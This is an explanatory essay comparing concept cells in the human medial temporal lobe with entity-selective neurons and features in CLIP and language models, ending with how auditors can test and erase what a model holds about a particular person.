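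The simplest reason to reject the idea that each concept has exactly one neuron is that researchers would almost never find it. If each concept had only one of the region's billion neurons, a session with 42 units and 88 pictures would have about a 4-in-a-million chance of including a neuron and its matching picture. Yet researchers found responsive units in session after session. The 2005 paper adds that finding an effective picture for a neuron within half an hour suggests many other pictures would have worked too.

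Some neurons also respond to several concepts within one session. In the 2005 study, eight of the 51 units did, although six of those eight were multi-units and could have combined two neurons. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) found that 7 of 35 responsive units responded to more than one identity.

A weaker version of the idea, that each concept has a large group of neurons that respond only to it, is harder to rule out. If 20,000 concepts divided a billion neurons equally, each would have 50,000, and a typical session would produce only about 0.2 responses, far fewer than researchers observe. But the division need not be equal. Waydo and colleagues point out that these neurons may signal how recent or familiar something is, in which case the region might represent only a few hundred things at a time. With 200 things,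 a sparseness of 0.54% means each neuron responds to about one of them. The recordings therefore rule out a single cell for each concept, but whether they rule out dedicated groups depends on how many concepts the region represents at once.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. *An extension of the localist representation theory* argues that the brain makes wide use of grandmother cells, citing neurons such as the one that responds to Oprah Winfrey. Quian Quiroga and colleagues accept that researchers could identify a person from the firing of very few such neurons, but they deny that any of those neurons responds only to that person.

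When a neuron responds to several concepts, they are usually related. Some neurons responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who starred in "Friends"; to the Leaning Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower; or to Luke Skywalker and Yoda. *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (De Falco, Ison and colleagues, 2016) confirmed this pattern using association scores from the patients and from the web. CLIP's Trump neuron similarly responds to his associates, though more weakly. Neighbouring neurons in the brain, however, usually respond to unrelated things.

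### Personal relevance and familiarity

The clearest evidence on which concepts single neurons respond to comes from a 2009 study by Viskontas and colleagues. According to Rey and colleagues' 2014 review, the study found that pictures of the patients themselves, their families and the experimenters were the most likely to get a response, followed by celebrities and then strangers. Rey and colleagues infer that the more relevant a person is to the patient, the more neurons respond to that person. The inference is reasonable, because the more neurons respond to a picture, the more likely a small random sample is to include one of them.

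Relevance is hard to separate from familiarity, since most people have seen their relatives far more often than any celebrity. The experimenters are an exception, because patients first met them during the hospital stay and had known them for only a day or two by the time of the 2009 recordings with spoken names, according to National Geographic's *The Legend of Grandmother Cells Continues*. But patients also saw the experimenters often during the stay, so recent exposure could explain the result as well as relevance could. A better test would compare people the patient sees often but cares little about, such as a neighbour, with people the patient cares about but rarely sees.

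Rey and colleagues give two examples that suggest recent news affects which people a neuron responds to. In one patient, a neuron responded to Prince William and Kate Middleton four weeks before their wedding, when it was widely covered in the news, although the patient was not particularly interested in the royal family. Another patient had a neuron that responded to the cricketer Alastair Cook two months after his success in a series against Australia. Nobody recorded the same neurons before the events or long after them, so the examples can't show that the news caused the responses.

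The neurons keep responding to pictures that have become familiar. Rey and colleagues showed four patients the same pictures 25 to 35 times. The responses weakened at first, then levelled off above the resting rate after about 15 presentations. A neuron that signalled only novelty should have stopped responding. In monkeys, Landi and Freiwald (2021) found cells near the front of the temporal lobe that respond to familiar faces.

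Responses also depend on the kind of concept and the brain region. Neurons in the amygdala respond more readily to animals than to people, landmarks or objects, while the parahippocampal cortex has neurons that represent locations. Some differences between concepts may therefore depend on where doctors placed the electrodes.

### The same person in different situations

Many researchers think concept cells serve memory rather than recognition. Quian Quiroga and colleagues noted in 2005 that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. Concept cells also fire when there is no picture to recognise, such as when a patient imagines a person or recalls a film clip. This evidence is indirect, because researchers can't silence a single cell in a patient to see what the patient forgets, whereas they can silence a single neuron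 in an artificial network and test the effect.

These cells seem to respond to a person or place regardless of the situation. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) had patients learn two different stories about the same person or place. Among neurons that had initially responded to that person or place, 97% showed no change with the story during learning, and 100% showed none during recall. Cells that serve memory might have been expected to respond to a person only in a particular situation, and hippocampal activity in rodents does depend strongly on context. Quian Quiroga concludes that the brain remembers two meetings with a friend by activating the same cells for the friend each time, together with other cells for each setting.

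Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, looked for neurons that represent context. Sixteen patients saw a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", followed by two pictures to compare. The researchers recorded 3,109 neurons and found 597 whose firing depended on the picture and 200 whose firing depended on the question. One neuron responded to a picture of a biscuit whatever the question. Another responded to every picture, but only after the question "Older?"

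Only 50 neurons responded to a particular combination of picture and question, such as a train when the patient had to judge which image was brighter, but that is still far more than the three or so expected by chance. Context also changed the firing of 73 of the 597 picture neurons. One responded only to a hamburger, but more strongly when the patient had to say which item they had last seen in real life. So cells for people and things are mostly insensitive to context, but probably not as completely as the 2025 study suggests. The context here was a task rather than a place or an event, and places and events may matter for memory in other ways.

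Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, followed such cells overnight. They recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients, and 339 of them responded to at least one picture. They excluded 25 that responded to more than one picture, so the remaining 314 were selective partly by definition. Of these, 86 also responded to the written name for their picture.

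| Region | Selective units | Also responded to the name | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | 93 | 40 | 43% |
| Hippocampus | 98 | 31 | 32% |
| Parahippocampal cortex | 123 | 15 | 12% |

The other 228 units may respond to how a picture looks rather than to who or what it shows. One of the 86 responded to the picture and name of "Professor Elger". An epileptologist at the hospital with the same name co-wrote the study.

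In the evening, patients learned a simple story that linked up to 12 of the pictures. When they later retold it from memory, cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active in the seconds before each cell's picture appeared on the screen. During deep sleep, the cells for the story's characters and objects became active together again, but not in the order of the story. The cells had already responded to their pictures and names before the patients learned the story, so learning seems to have linked existing cells rather than created new ones for the episode.

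### How a concept cell might form

Neurons' responses to experimenters show that new concept cells can form within days. Rey and colleagues' review also cites work by Ison and colleagues in which concept cells rapidly encoded new associations. But researchers usually find a cell after it has become selective, so they rarely see how its selectivity develops.

Cells may start out representing whole episodes. Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, asked patients to imagine a scene that combined an animal with one or two other pictures, such as a face and a place. Later they showed the animal and asked for the rest. They looked for neurons that fired unusually strongly both when patients imagined a scene and when they recalled it, and found 136 among 585 hippocampal neurons in one experiment and 38 among 216 in another. In the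 second experiment, they also showed the pictures separately to exclude neurons that responded to just one of them.

These proportions overstate how common such neurons are, because each neuron could qualify on any scene and the researchers did not correct for these multiple chances when classifying individual neurons. In the parahippocampal region, 15 of 104 neurons (14%) qualified, no more than expected by chance. In the hippocampus, significantly more neurons qualified than in shuffled data, which is the evidence for episode neurons there. After adjusting for the smaller number of forgotten scenes, the researchers found no fewer of these neurons for forgotten scenes than for remembered ones, so it is unclear how much the neurons contribute to successful recall.

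In *On the origin of memory neurons in the human hippocampus* (2025), Kolibius and colleagues try to reconcile the two kinds of cell by proposing that episode neurons turn into concept neurons as memories overlap. The neurons that are most excitable at the time join a new memory, and reactivating a neuron makes it more excitable. Suppose you meet someone in a café, and some neurons come to represent that meeting. When you meet the same person in a park, you remember the café, so those neurons are likely to join the new memory too. After many meetings in different places, the person is the only thing the memories have in common, so the neurons they share come to represent that person.

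If this is right, repetition alone should not produce a neuron specific to one person. If you only ever met someone in the café, the neurons that respond to them should also respond to the café. The proposal would also explain why concepts that share a neuron are usually related. Its main weakness is that nobody has recorded one neuron from a patient's first meeting with someone through several later ones. This may be possible if the person they meet is a member of the hospital staff.

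### Faces, names and populations

A neuron that seems to respond to one person might instead respond to a type of face. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe neurons that respond to any face within a region of a space of facial features, where people who look alike are close together. If a screening session includes only one person from that region, the neuron will look like a concept cell for that person.

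This could explain many of the cells that respond only to pictures, and some that respond to two people, such as Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who share a hair colour as well as a television series. Appearance can't easily explain responses to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, who look nothing alike, or to written and spoken names, which have no facial features. It also can't easily explain firing that changes with the perceived person while the picture stays the same. The region may contain both neurons that respond to visual features and neurons that respond to a person, and the first kind may supply visual information to the second. Testing each selective neuron with names and with several lookalikes would help to distinguish the two kinds.

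Other researchers find that information is spread over many neurons. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* analysed 721 neurons with a model that learned to predict from their firing which of five categories a picture belonged to. Within each group of neurons, a large share contributed to the prediction, but each only at certain moments. Such a model can use faint changes in firing that a five-standard-deviation threshold would ignore, so a study that looks for strong responses will tend to find a sparser code. The two results also differ because a category covers many individuals. The same hippocampus could encode a category through weak responses across many neurons and a particular person through strong responses in a few.

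## What do theories of coding predict, and do brains and networks agree?

Theories of neural coding give good reasons for a brain or network to represent each thing with only a few active units, but weaker reasons to reserve any of those units for one person or place. Some theories also depend on pressures that affect brains but not artificial networks, such as the need to limit the energy neurons use to fire. A CLIP neuron for a celebrity and a similar neuron in a patient's brain may therefore exist for different reasons.

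### Local, sparse and dense codes

A local code gives each entity its own unit. A distributed code represents each entity with a pattern of several active units, and each unit belongs to many patterns. A distributed code is sparse if a small share of the units is active at a time and dense if a large share is. The table compares local, sparse and dense codes for 1,000 units that can only be on or off.

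| Code | Active units | Possible patterns | Bits per active unit | Units that two random patterns share, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Sparse | 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Dense | any number, usually about 500 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2 | 250 |

The local code conveys the most information per active unit, but it can represent only 1,000 entities. Using ten active units gives more patterns than anyone could need and is only slightly less efficient. This efficiency matters in the brain because spikes use a lot of energy (Quian Quiroga, 2019, *Plugging in to Human Memory*). Ordinary training doesn't penalize active neurons, so saving energy can't explain selective neurons in a language model.

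The amount of overlap affects how fast a system can safely learn. Suppose learning a fact about someone changes the connections of the units that represent them. In the dense code, about half of those units also belong to any other given person, so the change disturbs what the system has stored about everyone else. In the sparse code, two random patterns have no units in common about 90% of the time. *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) reports that David Marr proposed in 1971 that the hippocampus uses sparse codes for this reason. But Rolls, Treves and Tovee note that distributed codes, which overlap more, generalise better to new inputs and still work when part of the network is damaged.

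Bowers and colleagues stress that a code can be sparse even if each unit responds to many different things, so sparse coding doesn't imply dedicated units. If the sparse code in the table stored a million entities, each unit would be active for about 10,000 of them.

### Few active cells with specific meanings

The classic argument for selective neurons comes from Horace Barlow's 1972 paper *Single units and sensation*. Barlow proposed that sensory systems represent the world as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible, and that a high-level neuron stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Describing a scene takes several words, so several of these neurons would be active at once. His proposal is therefore less extreme than the idea of a grandmother cell, a single neuron that would represent a person by itself.

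Barlow later argued that to learn that two events are connected, a brain has to compare how often they co-occur with how often each occurs. The activity of a unit dedicated to one event provides that event's count, but the activity of shared units also reflects other events. Barlow and Gardner-Medwin (2000), in *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting*, add that local codes make events easier to detect in noise. Gardner-Medwin and Barlow (2001), in *The Limits of Counting Accuracy in Distributed Neural Representations*, conclude that counting rare but important events efficiently takes more active cells than counting common or unimportant ones.

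Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 that a preference for few active units can produce meaningful units without any labels. Their model rebuilt small patches of natural photographs by adding up as few patterns as possible from a learned dictionary. Its loss, like a sparse autoencoder's, combined reconstruction error with a penalty on activity. As *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning* recounts, the learned patterns resembled those that cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to. V1 cells respond to edges, which recur in almost every picture, and the same method would give a person a unit only if that person were also a recurring component of the data.

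The resemblance to V1 doesn't show that the brain learns by making its activity sparser. *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (Berkes, White and Fiser, 2009) reports recordings from ferrets of different ages and from rats under different levels of anaesthesia, made while the animals watched natural films. Activity became less sparse with visual experience, the opposite of what such learning should produce, and it was sparser in anaesthetised rats than in awake ones. The recordings are from the visual cortex, so they don't show what happens in the medial temporal lobe.

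### Holding several things in mind

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argues that selective units help a system keep several things in short-term memory. Suppose four units represent four people. Ann activates units 1 and 2, Ben 3 and 4, Carol 1 and 3, and Dan 2 and 4. Thinking of Ann and Ben activates all four units, and so does thinking of Carol and Dan. Psychologists call this ambiguity the superposition catastrophe, where "superposition" means activating several patterns at once. With one unit per person, every combination of people activates a different set of units.

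Bowers and colleagues tested the idea in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014). They trained a network to hold several words at once, and it learned units for single letters and single words. The more words it had to hold, the more of these units it learned.

In a 2015 study, Bowers and colleagues trained a network with 200 internal units to repeat lists of up to nine words. The vocabulary had 1,000 possible three-letter words. After training on 30 of them, the network could recall lists of those words but failed on new ones. After training on 300, it could recall new words too, and the researchers found that it had learned local codes. A unit for a whole training word would help little with a new word, so the useful units presumably represented parts of words, such as single letters. The result therefore supports dedicated units for reusable parts more than a dedicated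 unit for each person or place.

Sparse codes can also avoid the catastrophe. If ten random patterns from the sparse code in the table are active at once, about 96 of the 1,000 units are on. If the system stores a million other random patterns, the chance that any of them fits within those 96 units is only about 1 in 23,000. With ten dense patterns, only about one unit stays off, and more than half of all other patterns would fit. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) finds that networks can store sequences in a single distributed pattern at about half a bit per neuron. Bowers's argument is therefore a good reason to avoid dense codes, but not a reason to require local ones. Language models also have less need to blend items, because they compute separate activations for each token.

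In 2009, Bowers defended local codes mainly with evidence from single-neuron recordings. Plaut and McClelland replied in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), before the simulations, that a few selective responses can't show that a neuron represents one thing. In one study they discuss, a single neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces, but it could have been responding to a feature that the other 26 faces lacked.

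Plaut and McClelland also question what counts as one thing. A unit for toast would treat every slice alike, while a unit for this morning's slice would not help recognise tomorrow's. This problem is serious for a general theory of local codes but smaller for named people and places. They accept that a particular grandmother is among the least problematic cases.

One account of distributed codes suggests why entities might get selective units. When similar inputs call for similar responses, networks tend to learn denser codes, because overlap helps them generalise. When similar inputs call for unrelated responses, as in recognising faces or words, networks tend to learn sparser codes to avoid interference. Two people can look alike but have nothing else in common, so what a brain or artificial network has learned about one may be wrong about the other.

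Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, doubt that classifying codes as local or distributed is useful and favour measuring how sparse they are. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that very finely tuned neurons may exist but dispute their role in recognition.

### Storing features and reading them back

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, shows how little space a sparse code needs. Suppose there are *d* possible features, at most *k* of them are active at once, and each of a layer's *m* numbers is a weighted sum of the features. With suitable weights, which random ones usually are, it is possible to recover the active features exactly when *m* is proportional to

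*k* log(*d*/*k*)

The decoder does this by searching for the smallest set of feature values that would produce those *m* numbers. A single neuron in the next layer can't do this search, because it only computes a simple function of one weighted sum.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that the space a layer needs, *m*, must grow almost as fast as *k*² if one fixed weighted sum has to read each feature accurately whichever other features are active. With a million features, and ignoring constant factors, going from 10 active features to 20 multiplies the space needed by about 1.9 for the search and by about 3 to 4 for the weighted sums.

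The *k*² comes from the worst case. Random directions in *m* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*m*. If the overlaps of *k* active features all push a reading the same way, the error is about *k*/√*m*, and keeping it below *ε* takes about *k*²/*ε*² dimensions. If the signs vary at random, most of the errors cancel and the total is about √(*k*/*m*), so about *k*/*ε*² dimensions are enough. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves more precisely that dimensions proportional to *k* log *d* are enough to read the features of any given input with high probability.

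So a network can store an entity, and read it accurately most of the time, without dedicating a unit to it. A dedicated dimension makes the reading accurate whatever combination of other features is active. This could be worthwhile for a feature that many later neurons use, but the theorems don't predict which features will get a dedicated dimension during training.

A probe can read a feature accurately even if the feature doesn't have a dimension to itself. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but a probe can still read "cat" perfectly if its direction is at right angles to "happy". When features outnumber dimensions, though, the probes can't avoid all interference.

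### Why a short code is not a dedicated unit

Claude Shannon's information theory seems to offer a simpler link between frequency and dedicated units. An efficient code keeps the average message short by giving common symbols short codes. A symbol with probability *p* gets about −log₂ *p* bits, so a symbol that appears once in a thousand gets about 10 bits, and one that appears once in a million gets about 20.

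However, a symbol with a short code can share its parts with other symbols. In Morse code, E, the most common letter in English, is a single dot, but dots also appear in every other letter except T, M and O.

The same would happen in a brain that kept the average number of active cells as low as possible. With 1,000 units, the 1,000 most common entities would get one unit each, and the next 499,500 would each get a pair. Each unit would fire for its own entity and as part of 999 pairs. Two common entities seen together would also activate the same units as one rarer entity. Shannon's rule avoids this problem because it assumes symbols arrive one at a time, whereas a photograph or sentence often involves several entities at once.

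Brains and networks also don't fit the rule well. A layer of a language model has the same number of neurons whether the text is about someone famous or someone obscure, so common entities don't get shorter codes. In the brain, more cells seem to respond to relatives than to celebrities, but a code that saved spikes on familiar people would use fewer cells for relatives. The frequency threshold in sparse autoencoders comes from competition for a limited number of latents, not from this rule.

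### Comparing CLIP with the hippocampus

CLIP's person neurons resemble human concept cells, so Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) compared the two systems directly in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*. They used existing fMRI scans of five people who had each seen 50 pictures 35 times. fMRI measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons.

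For every pair of pictures, the researchers calculated how different the patterns of brain activity were, and did the same for each artificial network. They then measured how well the two sets of differences matched. Across all the voxels in the hippocampus, the participants' patterns didn't agree with one another, so the researchers kept only the 30 voxels that responded most strongly. In those voxels, the participants' patterns agreed more than they would by chance.

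As a group, the four networks trained on images together with text or sound matched the hippocampus significantly better than networks trained only on images or only on text. They matched it about as well as the participants matched one another. Two of the four were trained on a much smaller dataset than CLIP's, so the size of CLIP's training data probably doesn't fully explain the result. But no comparison between individual networks was significant, including the one between CLIP and ResNet, an image classifier of similar design.

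This is weak evidence that learning from several kinds of data makes a network more like the hippocampus, and almost no evidence about dedicated units. The participants' responses agreed only slightly even in the best voxels, so that level of agreement is easy to match. The pictures showed categories of object, whereas the best-known concept cells respond to particular people. Neighbouring neurons in this region usually respond to unrelated things, so a voxel would blur their responses.

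### Shared causes and resemblances

| | Human medial temporal lobe | Artificial networks | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associates | Some cells respond to two related people or places | CLIP's Trump neuron responds weakly to his associates | Probably a shared cause |
| Pictures and names | Some cells respond to both | Some CLIP neurons respond to both | Possibly a shared cause |
| Frequency and familiarity | Relatives get more responses than celebrities | Common concepts are more likely to have a latent | Only look alike |
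| Context | Responses mostly stay the same | Entity cells in Qwen respond steadily across prompts | Only look alike |
| Units per concept | Perhaps a million or more | One or a few in the known cases | Different |
| Speed of learning | A few exposures can be enough | Gradual, over many examples | Different |

Of the similarities between brains and networks, responses to associated things have the strongest claim to a shared statistical cause, because experiments in both link these responses to things occurring together. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) describes how Ison and colleagues found cells that responded to one picture but not to another, then showed patients the two combined. For example, if a cell had responded to Jennifer Aniston but not to the Eiffel Tower, the patient would see an edited picture of her standing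 near the tower. After several exposures, such cells responded to the second picture as well. In the toy networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, which learn by a different mechanism, words that appeared in the same passages likewise came to have overlapping directions.

Some human cells and CLIP neurons may respond to both a person's picture and their name because people and CLIP both encounter names alongside faces, and neither can work out a name from a face alone. However, CLIP's image neurons respond to a name only when it is written in a picture, whereas some human cells also respond to the spoken name. Nobody has tested whether such cells would form in someone who had learned to recognise faces without names.

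The results on frequency and familiarity measure different things. In patients, the chance of a response depends on how many cells respond to a person, so a celebrity who rarely gets a response could still have a large group of cells. The study of Claude 3 Sonnet measured whether a concept had any latent at all. Personal interest also matters in patients. Quian Quiroga shows one neuron that responded to equations in a patient interested in mathematics, and another that responded to the character Mr. T in a fan of *Rocky III*. A network's nearest equivalent to interest is how much a concept helps it predict text or captions.

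Qwen's entity cells respond steadily across prompts partly because the search selected neurons for that property. In humans, researchers selected cells for their response to a person or place, then found that changing the story made little difference to that response. Quian Quiroga suggests that this independence from context may be unique to humans. If so, the need to save energy or space can't fully explain it, since rats and monkeys have that need too.

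Real neurons are noisy and can die, which gives brains a reason to use many cells for each concept. An artificial neuron always gives the same output for the same input, so one can be enough. The brain's size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the proportions differ too. Waydo and colleagues estimated that roughly 0.5% of cells in the medial temporal lobe respond to a typical picture, while one neuron is about 0.04% of the CLIP layer that researchers catalogued.

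Marr's argument for sparse codes also applies better to the hippocampus, which has to store new experiences quickly without damaging old memories, than to CLIP or Qwen. Those networks learned gradually from examples in mixed order, which reduces interference with earlier learning, so their selective neurons need another explanation. A language model can use a new person's name as soon as it appears in a prompt, but it does this without changing its weights, so it doesn't form a new neuron for that person.

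## Can an auditor tell what a model holds about a particular person?

An auditor who can read a model's activations may find a feature for a very famous person and test what it does. For almost everyone else, the auditor will probably find no such feature, even if the model can state facts about them. Auditors usually want to know whether the model has information about the person, which facts it holds, and whether an attempt to remove those facts worked.

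What a model holds about a particular person can matter legally, because European data protection law (the GDPR) lets people ask a company to erase their personal data. Regulators disagree about whether this right covers a model's weights. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) reports that authorities in Hamburg and Denmark argued that weights don't store personal data, while the European Data Protection Board holds that a model trained on such data can't always count as anonymous.

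### How many mentions a person needs

The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 12 million alive latents. A concept had an even chance of having a latent in it if the concept made up roughly one token in 12 million, or about one mention per hundred novels' worth of text. A person mentioned this often would appear about 800,000 times in 10 trillion tokens of training data. The table applies the same rule to less famous people. Its last column shows how often each would appear in 40 billion tokens, the amount of text OpenAI used for its GPT-4 autoencoder.

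| Mentions in 10 trillion tokens | Alive latents needed for an even chance | Mentions in 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | about 12 million | 3,200 |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 400 |
| 2,000 | 5 billion | 8 |
| 50 | 200 billion | 0.2 |

To have a feature for someone with 2,000 mentions, perhaps a local politician or a mid-career scientist, a dictionary would need to be more than 300 times the size of the GPT-4 one. Eight mentions may also be too few for an autoencoder to learn from.

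These figures are rough. Templeton and colleagues measured the threshold on things with single-word names, not on people. A person's name usually has several tokens, other people may share it, and a text may name someone once and then use "she" for three pages. A latent that also fired on the pronouns would be active far more often than a count of names suggests. The calculation also assumes that the person is equally common in the model's training text and the autoencoder's. But even if the threshold for people were ten times lower, an autoencoder would need 500 million alive latents to reach it for someone with 2,000 mentions.

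An auditor could instead make the person more common in the autoencoder's training text, as Anthropic did with biological weapons. About 3,300 mentions in 40 billion tokens would bring anyone up to one mention per 12 million tokens. But the new latent might reflect the added text rather than anything the model had learned. To check, the auditor could add the same number of passages about an invented person. If that person got an equally good latent, the real person's latent would not be evidence that the model had learned about them.

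### Features that signal a familiar name

A model can also have features for whether it recognises a name, and these don't depend on how often any one person appears. Ferrando and colleagues looked for them in Google's Gemma 2 models, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each type of entity, they scored each latent by taking the share of known entities on which it fired and subtracting the share of unknown ones. They picked the latent with the highest minimum score across the four types, and reversed the subtraction to find a latent for unknown entities.

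The "known" latent fires on LeBron James and the film "12 Angry Men", while the "unknown" latent fires on the invented player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men", and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". A single extra letter can trigger the "unknown" latent for a famous name, so an auditor should try every common spelling.

These latents also affect the model's behavior. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown entities, and it refused to answer some of them. When they strengthened the "unknown" latent, it refused almost all of them, and when they removed the latent's direction from the model's weights, it refused far fewer than it had originally. Strengthening the latent also made the attention heads that retrieve facts about an entity attend less to the entity's name. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama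 3.1 8B. The interventions were also about twice the size of the activations they changed.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, has a related circuit. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replies that it can't find a record of him. Its "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar entities suppress them when the question is about someone like Michael Jordan. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport. But strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make it refuse the question about Jordan, so the circuit is only part of the explanation.

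Features specific to a person can encode facts about that person, unlike a general familiarity signal. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes adding features specific to Jordan to a prompt about Batkin. At double strength, they raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the model's top prediction.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

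A familiarity signal can be strong even when the facts are missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of its familiarity features were weakly active, which may have been enough to suppress a refusal.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured this gap in four Polish language models. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names of each kind. The spread of activity across a model's neurons, measured before it began its answer, separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with scores of 0.95 to 1.00 (0.5 is chance). Yet the smallest model answered correctly five times out of five for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for only 19. A more lenient marking scheme raised these counts to 6 and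 33. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented ones, the models admitted ignorance only three times, with two refusals and one hedge.

Few audits concern famous people, so the harder test is whether the signal distinguishes degrees of obscurity. In a follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) trained probes on twelve models, using 1,200 real Polish entities sorted by Wikipedia page views and 240 invented ones. In models adapted to Polish, the familiarity score rose with popularity, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11, although the probes still separated real names from invented ones. If a probe scores an obscure writer almost as high as a national celebrity, it may be detecting something about how invented names look.

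Extra training on Polish text seems to cause much of the difference. It raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. A familiarity probe may therefore work poorly for people whose press coverage is mainly in a language the model has seen little of. Every real entity in the follow-up had a Wikipedia article, so the results provide little evidence about private individuals.

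### Asking the model

An auditor can test what a model knows about a person by asking it directly, without access to its activations. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities. Each question included a short description, such as the person's job and field. A second model gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that was hard to guess and that the description didn't reveal. Invented people scored 0.02 or less, so a higher score is good evidence of real knowledge. On average, 40% of the models recognised a working researcher, 12% recognised a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 9% recognised someone listed as an author of OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.

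Asking a model whether it knows someone works much less well. When Li and Shi asked models which of two names they recognised better, the resulting rankings correlated at about 0.6 with how widely known each name was across other models, but had almost no relation to what the model itself could recall.

To find out which facts a model holds, Staufer tested whether it prefers the true value of a property to 100 false ones. The score starts from the model's surprise at a statement, which is its negative log-probability, or NLL. It has one correction for what the model would expect of anyone and another for what it would expect of someone with a similar name. With the settings in the paper, the first correction cancels out, which leaves

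*score*(*v*) = average NLL(*v* | similar names) − NLL(*v* | the person)

A fact counts as memorised if the true value *v* has the highest score. On a strict count, which requires consistent answers across eleven phrasings, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts tested for 100 well-known people and 22.4% for 100 lesser-known ones. If one successful phrasing is enough, the rate for well-known people rises above 80%. Luck explains only a little of that increase, since eleven independent guesses among about 100 equally plausible values would include the true one about 10% of the time. Staufer suggests that the lenient count may be the right one for erasure requests, because the legal test is whether someone could reasonably retrieve the data.

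The correction for similar names is weak, however. The similar names for "Jane Doe" include "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod". "Enaj" doesn't suggest a woman as "Jane" does, so the model's guess that Jane is female could still count as a memorised fact.

With ordinary people, an auditor can easily mistake a model's correct guess for knowledge. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), 303 EU residents checked what GPT-4o produced for their own names. It was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of 50 attributes, including sex or gender, hair colour and native language. But many of these are easy to guess from a name or from what is common in the population. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy was 50.3% among participants who thought their name revealed their background and 28.4% among the others. The paper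 concludes that the output alone can't show whether the model memorised a fact or inferred it. A correct full date of birth is better evidence of memorisation, since a guess would be right less than once in 35,000 tries.

### Has the model forgotten someone?

Reversing one neuron's activation while Qwen2.5-7B was running prevented it from recalling most of what it otherwise could about Barack Obama. This did not change the weights, so the model would recall Obama normally on the next run. Yona and colleagues describe their interventions as reversible and distinguish them from editing weights.

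Permanently deleting the neuron would not show that the model had lost the facts about Obama, since the neuron may only identify him while other parts of the network hold the facts. A question about "the 44th president of the United States" might still retrieve them. An auditor could also add the deleted neuron's usual output back into the residual stream. If the model then produced the facts again, the remaining weights still held them.

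Other methods look for the parts of a network that produce a particular piece of private text. *Leaking LoRa* (2025) describes one called DEPN, which scores neurons much as the search for knowledge neurons in BERT did, then sets those responsible for the text to zero. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) instead finds the layers that contribute most to each memorised item and edits their weights so that the model produces something harmless. Both target individual items, such as a phone number, so success with one doesn't show that the model has lost the rest of what it holds about the person.

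Removing information about a person in one language may also leave it available in another. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) separates neurons that contribute to leaks in every language tested from those that matter in only one. An auditor who checks a deletion only in English could miss neurons that matter only in another language.

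The wording of the test matters for the same reason. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented private facts, then tried to erase them by editing either neurons or learned features. It scored each erasure on the original question and on rewordings of it, because a model that no longer gives the fact when asked the original question can still reveal it when asked another way.

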